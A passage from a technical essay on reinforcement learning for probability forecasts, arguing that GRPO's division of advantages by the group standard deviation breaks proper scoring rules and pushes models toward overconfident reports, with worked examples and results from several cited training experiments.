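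The tilt is smaller when the reports are spread out. Bereket and Leskovec derived an approximate version of the formula for yes/no questions, then simulated the advantages for an event with probability 0.7 under several distributions of reports. The table gives the target formula's results for similar distributions under the quadratic score.

| Reports in the group | Target for a true probability of 0.7 |
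|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.70 |
| Average 0.66, standard deviation 0.15 | 0.79 |
| All very close to 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Average 0.98, standard deviation 0.02 | 0.98 |

A model that starts with scattered guesses therefore gets a nearly correct signal at first. The signal worsens as its reports settle near the right answer, and once the reports are extreme, the target is too.

With more than two outcomes, dividing by the standard deviation does not always produce overconfidence. Ye and colleagues show that it makes the target more extreme if scores vary least under the likelier outcomes, but can otherwise flatten the probabilities or shift probability from one outcome to another.

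Suppose outcomes A, B and C have probabilities 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20. Every rollout correctly gives C 0.20, but the rollouts vary slightly around the correct split of the other 0.80 between A and B. If C occurs, rollouts with a more even split get a slightly better quadratic score, because the sum of their squared errors is smaller. Dividing by the group's standard deviation magnifies this difference until it counts as much as the differences under A and B. Rollouts that give more to A score better when A occurs, which is 45% of the time, and those that give more to B score better when B or C occurs, which is 55% of the time. Training therefore moves probability from A to B until the reports settle near 0.40 each, even though A is more likely.

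### When ε is large enough to matter

If the scores vary much less than ε, the divisor is close to ε whatever happens, and the tilt nearly disappears. With p = r = 0.8 and the quadratic score, the target is 0.88 when the reports' standard deviation equals ε and 0.82 when it is a tenth of ε.

Reports in a real group are rarely that close together. Ye and colleagues used an ε of one millionth. If 15 rollouts report 0.80 and one reports 0.81, the standard deviation is 0.0025, or 2,500 times ε. If all 16 agree exactly, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the model.

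A developer could choose a much larger ε. With ε = 1 and reports that vary by about 0.05, the target for an honest 0.8 is 0.81. But the division then has almost no effect, so leaving it out would be simpler.

Shrinking the rewards has the same effect as raising ε. With an ε of one millionth, multiplying the scores by one ten-millionth lowers the target to 0.801. A tiny stake can therefore restore honest reporting, though for a reason unrelated to risk aversion. A smaller reduction, such as dividing the scores by 100, changes almost nothing because the standard deviation shrinks by the same factor.

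### Why the division removes risk aversion and properness together

The normalization argument claims that rescaling rewards makes risk attitude irrelevant. For group standardization this is true when the reports are close together. In such a group, a rollout's score differs from the group's average by the slope of the scoring rule times r_i − r̄, where r_i is the rollout's report and r̄ is the average report. The group's deviation is the size of the same slope times s. Dividing one by the other cancels the slope and leaves (r_i − r̄)/s if the event occurs and −(r_i − r̄)/s if it does not. The average advantage is

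(2p − 1) × (r_i − r̄)/s.

Applying a smooth increasing utility function to the score multiplies the slope by the marginal utility U', which also cancels. The utility function does not appear in the formula, so it cannot distort the report.

It doesn't depend on the scoring rule either. A proper rule makes honesty optimal by setting how steeply the reward changes with the report under each outcome. Near r = 0.8, raising the report lowers the reward four times as much if the event doesn't occur as it raises the reward if the event does, which exactly offsets odds of 4 to 1. The division makes the gain and the loss equal, so they no longer offset the odds. The average advantage is then the same, up to a constant, as if the reward were the probability given to whatever happened, which is the improper rule that tempted the weather forecaster to exaggerate.

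The table shows where training takes the reports for an event with probability 0.8. It assumes that the code applies any transformation before subtracting the group mean and that the reports stay close together.

| Reward | Mean-centering alone | With division by the group's deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic or logarithmic score | 0.80 | 1 |
| Exponential utility of the quadratic score, c = 1 | 0.720 | 1 |
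| Square root of the quadratic score | 0.737 | 1 |
| Quadratic score with losses counted twice | 0.667 | 1 |
| Probability given to what happened | 1 | 1 |

For some transformations, the cancellation is exact even if the reports are far apart. Ye and colleagues point out that when ε is zero, the standardized advantages stay the same if the scores are multiplied by one positive number when the event occurs and by another when it does not. Loss aversion does this to reports above 1/2, since it doubles the differences between scores only when the event does not occur. In a group of two, any increasing transformation cancels, because it cannot change which score is higher.

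### What happened in training

Bereket and Leskovec's experiment with 20 categories gave almost exactly the predicted result. With the full GRPO method, the minimal model came to report 0.01, the lowest value available, for every category with a rate below 1/2, and 0.99 for every category above it. The calibration error, which is the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, was 0.239. Bereket and Leskovec had drawn the rates at random between 0 and 1, and for rates spread evenly over that range, reporting this way gives an error of 0.24.

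The three methods that don't divide by the standard deviation had similar errors. The error was 0.002 both with mean-centering alone and with REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), whose baseline is the average reward of the other rollouts. It was 0.005 with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains a separate model to predict the reward.

When Bereket and Leskovec turned the reports into yes/no predictions, all four methods were 75% accurate. A developer who tracked only accuracy would not have noticed that full GRPO's reports no longer distinguished a category with a rate of 0.6 from one with a rate of 0.9. Those reports ranked a random positive case above a random negative one 75% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 82% for the other methods.

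Clipping the ratio of new to old response probabilities did not explain the overconfidence. Bereket and Leskovec made ten updates per batch and tested two limits on this ratio, one strict enough to clip very often. The error stayed at 0.239 for full GRPO and never exceeded 0.008 for the other methods.

In their test on gene experiments, the language model Qwen3-4B had to state the probability that reducing one gene's activity with CRISPR would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity in the cell. The methods compared as follows on genes the model had not seen in training.

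| Method | Calibration error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with the division | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO with mean-centering alone | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.038 | 67% |

The comparison probably overstates the harm a careful developer would see. Bereket and Leskovec chose the training step with the best validation reward for the three well-calibrated methods, and used the same step for full GRPO, whose validation reward had started falling much earlier. They did this to see where its predictions would end up. Stopping full GRPO sooner would presumably have given a less overconfident model.

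Ye and colleagues tested a much larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, on real-world events, many of them with more than two possible outcomes. They trained it with two scores, each with and without the division, in groups of 16 rollouts. The table gives the results at step 39. The Brier score here is the sum of squared errors over all the options, so lower is better. An invalid forecast gets the worst possible score.

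| Reward and method | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Invalid forecasts out of 3,188 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic reward, with division | 0.763 | −2.005 | 121 |
| Quadratic reward, without division | 0.673 | −1.515 | 3 |
| Logarithmic reward, with division | 0.779 | −2.127 | 10 |
| Logarithmic reward, without division | 0.687 | −1.542 | 13 |

The model had a Brier score of 0.731 before training, so training with the division made its forecasts worse. Giving every option the same probability would have scored 0.771, slightly better than the model trained on the logarithmic reward with the division.

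Invalid forecasts account for about half of the difference under the quadratic reward. Without them, the Brier scores would be roughly 0.714 and 0.672. The logarithmic reward gives a cleaner comparison, because few forecasts were invalid with either method and the gap stays above 0.09 when those are excluded.

Among forecasts valid under both methods, the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant (p = 0.099 and 0.114). Most of the damage was to calibration. The reports became too extreme, as the theory predicts for yes/no questions.

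The proof assumes that every rollout in a group has the same information, but in this experiment each rollout ran its own searches and could find different articles. The result suggests that the problem does not depend on that assumption. The confidence intervals cover only variation between questions, so they do not show how much the size of the effect would change if the training were repeated.

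### The case for keeping the division

GRPO's designers did not have forecasts in mind, and on problems with a right answer, the division plausibly serves to even out how much each question influences the model. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that for right-or-wrong rewards, the group's standard deviation is also the size of the training update. The deviation is 0.5 if 8 of 16 answers are right and 0.24 if only one is, so without the division, the evenly split question has about twice as much influence.

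Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* why evening this out could speed up training. When the gradient for a question changes quickly as the model learns, a large step may overshoot. They prove that the variance of the question's rewards limits how quickly its gradient can change. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives smaller steps on questions where overshooting is a danger and larger steps on the others.

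Under the paper's assumptions, dividing by the standard deviation multiplies a bound on the remaining gradient by about 2.5 times the average standard deviation. This lowers the bound if the average is below 0.4, for example if the model solves every problem either less than 20% or more than 80% of the time. The proof assumes that each question has one correct answer, that the gradients are exact and that training on one question does not interfere with the others.

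The experimental support is moderate. An earlier version of *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* reported that the division consistently improved stability and convergence. In the later version, the division helped a 1.5-billion-parameter model, mostly in the middle of training. At 7 billion parameters, however, Ge and colleagues could not statistically distinguish its results from those of batch-wide normalization or no normalization.

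Even if the benefit is real, the argument doesn't carry over to forecasts. When an answer's reward is fixed, the division multiplies a question's whole gradient by one positive number, which changes how fast the model learns from that question but not which answer is best. In forecasting, the gradient is an average over possible outcomes, and the division multiplies each outcome's part by a different number. This changes the direction of the average, so the model learns to give the wrong report, and better-sized steps only make it learn this faster.

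A more practical objection is that training may fail without the division. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to use software tools, with separate rewards for correct tool calls and the required output format. With the division, 76% of its outputs had the correct format, averaged over five runs. With mean-centering alone, none did, although average accuracy was almost the same (29.3%, compared with 30.2% with the division).

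The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1. With mean-centering alone, groups whose answers differ in correctness can have much larger advantages than groups whose answers differ only in format, which may be why the model never learned the format. Liu and colleagues themselves attribute the failure to instability.

This is a good reason to check the weights of the other rewards after removing the division, but not to keep the division for a probability score. Ye and colleagues also combined a score with format penalties. When they removed the division, invalid forecasts stayed about as rare under the logarithmic reward and became much rarer under the quadratic one. Liu and colleagues propose dividing each reward by its own group standard deviation before adding the rewards together. This would not help with calibration, because the division would still distort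 the target of a probability score.

A developer who wants steps of similar size on every question could use a divisor that does not depend on the outcome. The code has access to the scoring rule and every report, so it can calculate each rollout's score under either outcome, and from those scores the group's two standard deviations, σ₁ and σ₀. Dividing by their average would even out the steps without changing which report in a group has the highest expected advantage. None of these experiments tested this divisor.

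Mean-centering alone is the simpler remedy, and it worked in every forecasting experiment described above. But it requires each rollout's reward to depend only on that rollout's response and the outcome. If a developer adds a bonus for reports that differ from the rest of the group, subtracting the group mean removes part of the bonus. Gao and colleagues show that when the bonus is based on comparing pairs of responses, less than half of the intended effect remains, whatever the group size, and none remains in groups of two.

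### Rollouts with different outcomes

A model that states its confidence in its own answers is in a different situation, because some of its rollouts may be right and others wrong. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained models to give an answer and a confidence in each rollout. The reward is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of the confidence.

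The division can be harmless. Suppose 80% of the rollouts answer A with confidence 0.8, the rest answer B with confidence 0.2, and one of the two answers must be right. If A is right, the rollouts earn 0.96 for A and −0.04 for B. If B is right, they earn −0.64 for A and 0.36 for B. The gap between the two rewards is 1 in both cases, so the standard deviation is 0.4 either way and the division does not tilt the target. With two competing answers, the division is harmless whenever the confidences add up to 1.

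If every rollout answers A, the outcome is again the same for the whole group, and the rollouts differ only in their confidence. If A is right 80% of the time, the target is again 0.94 instead of the honest 0.8. Unanimous groups also have a disproportionate influence because their rewards vary less. If the confidences vary by about 0.05, the standard deviation of the group's rewards is about 0.02 when A is right and 0.08 when it is wrong, compared with 0.4 in the divided group. A given difference in the reward for confidence therefore counts 20 times as much as in the divided group when A is right, and 5 times as much when it is wrong.

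This happens more often when groups are small and answers are consistent. If each rollout independently answers A with probability 0.8, all answer A in 41% of groups of four but in fewer than one in a thousand groups of 32. If the model becomes more consistent during training, unanimous groups become more common and the pressure towards overconfidence increases.

Damani and colleagues used groups of 32 and left out the division, following earlier work on forecasting. On a set of factual questions that require several steps of reasoning, their model had a calibration error of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a model trained only to answer correctly, and its accuracy was about one percentage point lower. Their result shows that a model can become well calibrated without the division, but they did not train a version with it, so we can't tell how much harm it would have done.
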